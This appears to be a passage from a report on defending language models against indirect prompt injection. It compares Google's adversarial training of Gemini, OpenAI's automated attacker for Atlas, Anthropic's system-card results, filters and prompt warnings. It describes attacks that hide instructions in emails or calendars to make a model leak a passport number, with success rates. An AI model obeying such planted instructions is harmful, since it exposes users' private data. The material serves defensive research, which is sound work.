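*Lessons from Defending Gemini* gives the most detailed account of a large developer's adversarial training. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google describes how it prepared the training data for Gemini 2.5:

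1. Write varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and handles private information.
2. Use automated attacks to generate thousands of hidden instructions that succeed against the model, and insert them into the conversations.
3. Produce a safe reply to each attack by adding a warning to the prompt, and keep only the replies that carry out the user's request and ignore the attacker's.

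Google fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar. Google then ran new attacks that tried to make each model reveal a passport number. TAP and Actor Critic write their attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random-looking tokens.

| Tool and model | TAP | Actor Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
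| Email, Gemini 2.0 | 99.8% | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| Email, Gemini 2.5 | 53.6% | 40.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Calendar, Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 59.6% | 0% |

Success rates fell by 47 percentage points on average, but TAP still nearly always succeeded with the calendar. Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Google suspects that, for attacks in ordinary language, the newer model's greater ability partly offset the benefit of the training.

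Testing Gemini 2.5 with attacks built for Gemini 2.0 would have made it look much more robust than it was. In a set of 1,799 prompts, those attacks succeeded 92% of the time against 2.0 but only 18% of the time against 2.5. Image classifiers retrained on a fixed set of attacked images showed the same pattern.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle of attacks and retraining for the agent in its web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find prompt injections. This attacker model can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning, which an outside attacker cannot see, and revise the injection before using it. When it finds a new class of successful injections, OpenAI trains the agent against them, focusing first on the attacks that currently work.

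In December 2025, OpenAI trained a new agent in response to one such discovery and delivered it to all Atlas users. OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after the update, so its effect is unknown. The company thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include test results. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Reporting only the coding result, or only single attempts, would make the model look much safer.

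Newer models resist prompt injection better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the company Gray Swan. A commentary on the next version's system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes a further improvement against injections hidden in material the model reads. These results reflect all of a model's training, so they do not show how much adversarial training contributed.

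### Defences that leave the main model alone

A developer can also use a separate classifier to block suspicious inputs or check replies. Mazeika and colleagues describe such filters as the most widely used defence in deployed products. When a new attack appears, the developer can retrain the filter or add a rule without changing the main model's weights, so the model's other skills are not at risk.

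Retraining a filter also takes less computation, because the filter can be much smaller. He and colleagues estimate that a LAT step takes about a sixth as much computation for the classifier with 1.4 billion weights as for the one with eight billion. Howe and colleagues' experiments apply directly here, since a spam detector is itself a filter. They suggest that a few rounds of adversarial training can make a filter much harder to fool, but that it may fail when the attack text appears somewhere new in the input.

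Filters also flag harmless requests by mistake. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 90% of the attacks but also flags 1% of the harmless requests. The filter would flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. Google allowed a 1% false-alarm rate when it tested a filter that looks for improbable text, and Google's best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Attacks written in ordinary language do not look improbable. Google's other classifiers, which asked a language model whether a reply seemed to follow an attacker's instructions, had middling results.

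An extra instruction in the prompt worked better in one of Google's tests. After the untrusted material, Google added a warning not to reveal private information. The table gives TAP's success rate with the calendar when the attack was adapted to each defence.

| Defence | TAP's success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 with no defence | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 with the warning | 10.8% |
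| Gemini 2.5 with the warning | 6.2% |

The warning was far more effective than the training in this case, and it required no retraining. But it would also stop the model from sharing private information when the user wants it shared, for example to book a flight. Adversarial training does not impose such a blanket rule.

Developers can use quick changes of this sort while they prepare a slower update to the weights. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic reports that it largely dealt with some weaknesses, including in child safety, by changing the standing instructions the model receives on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, and that it planned to address them when training future models. This approach has a limit, as shown in the Claude Opus 5 system card, published in July 2026. The model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than when customers used it through the API without those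 instructions.
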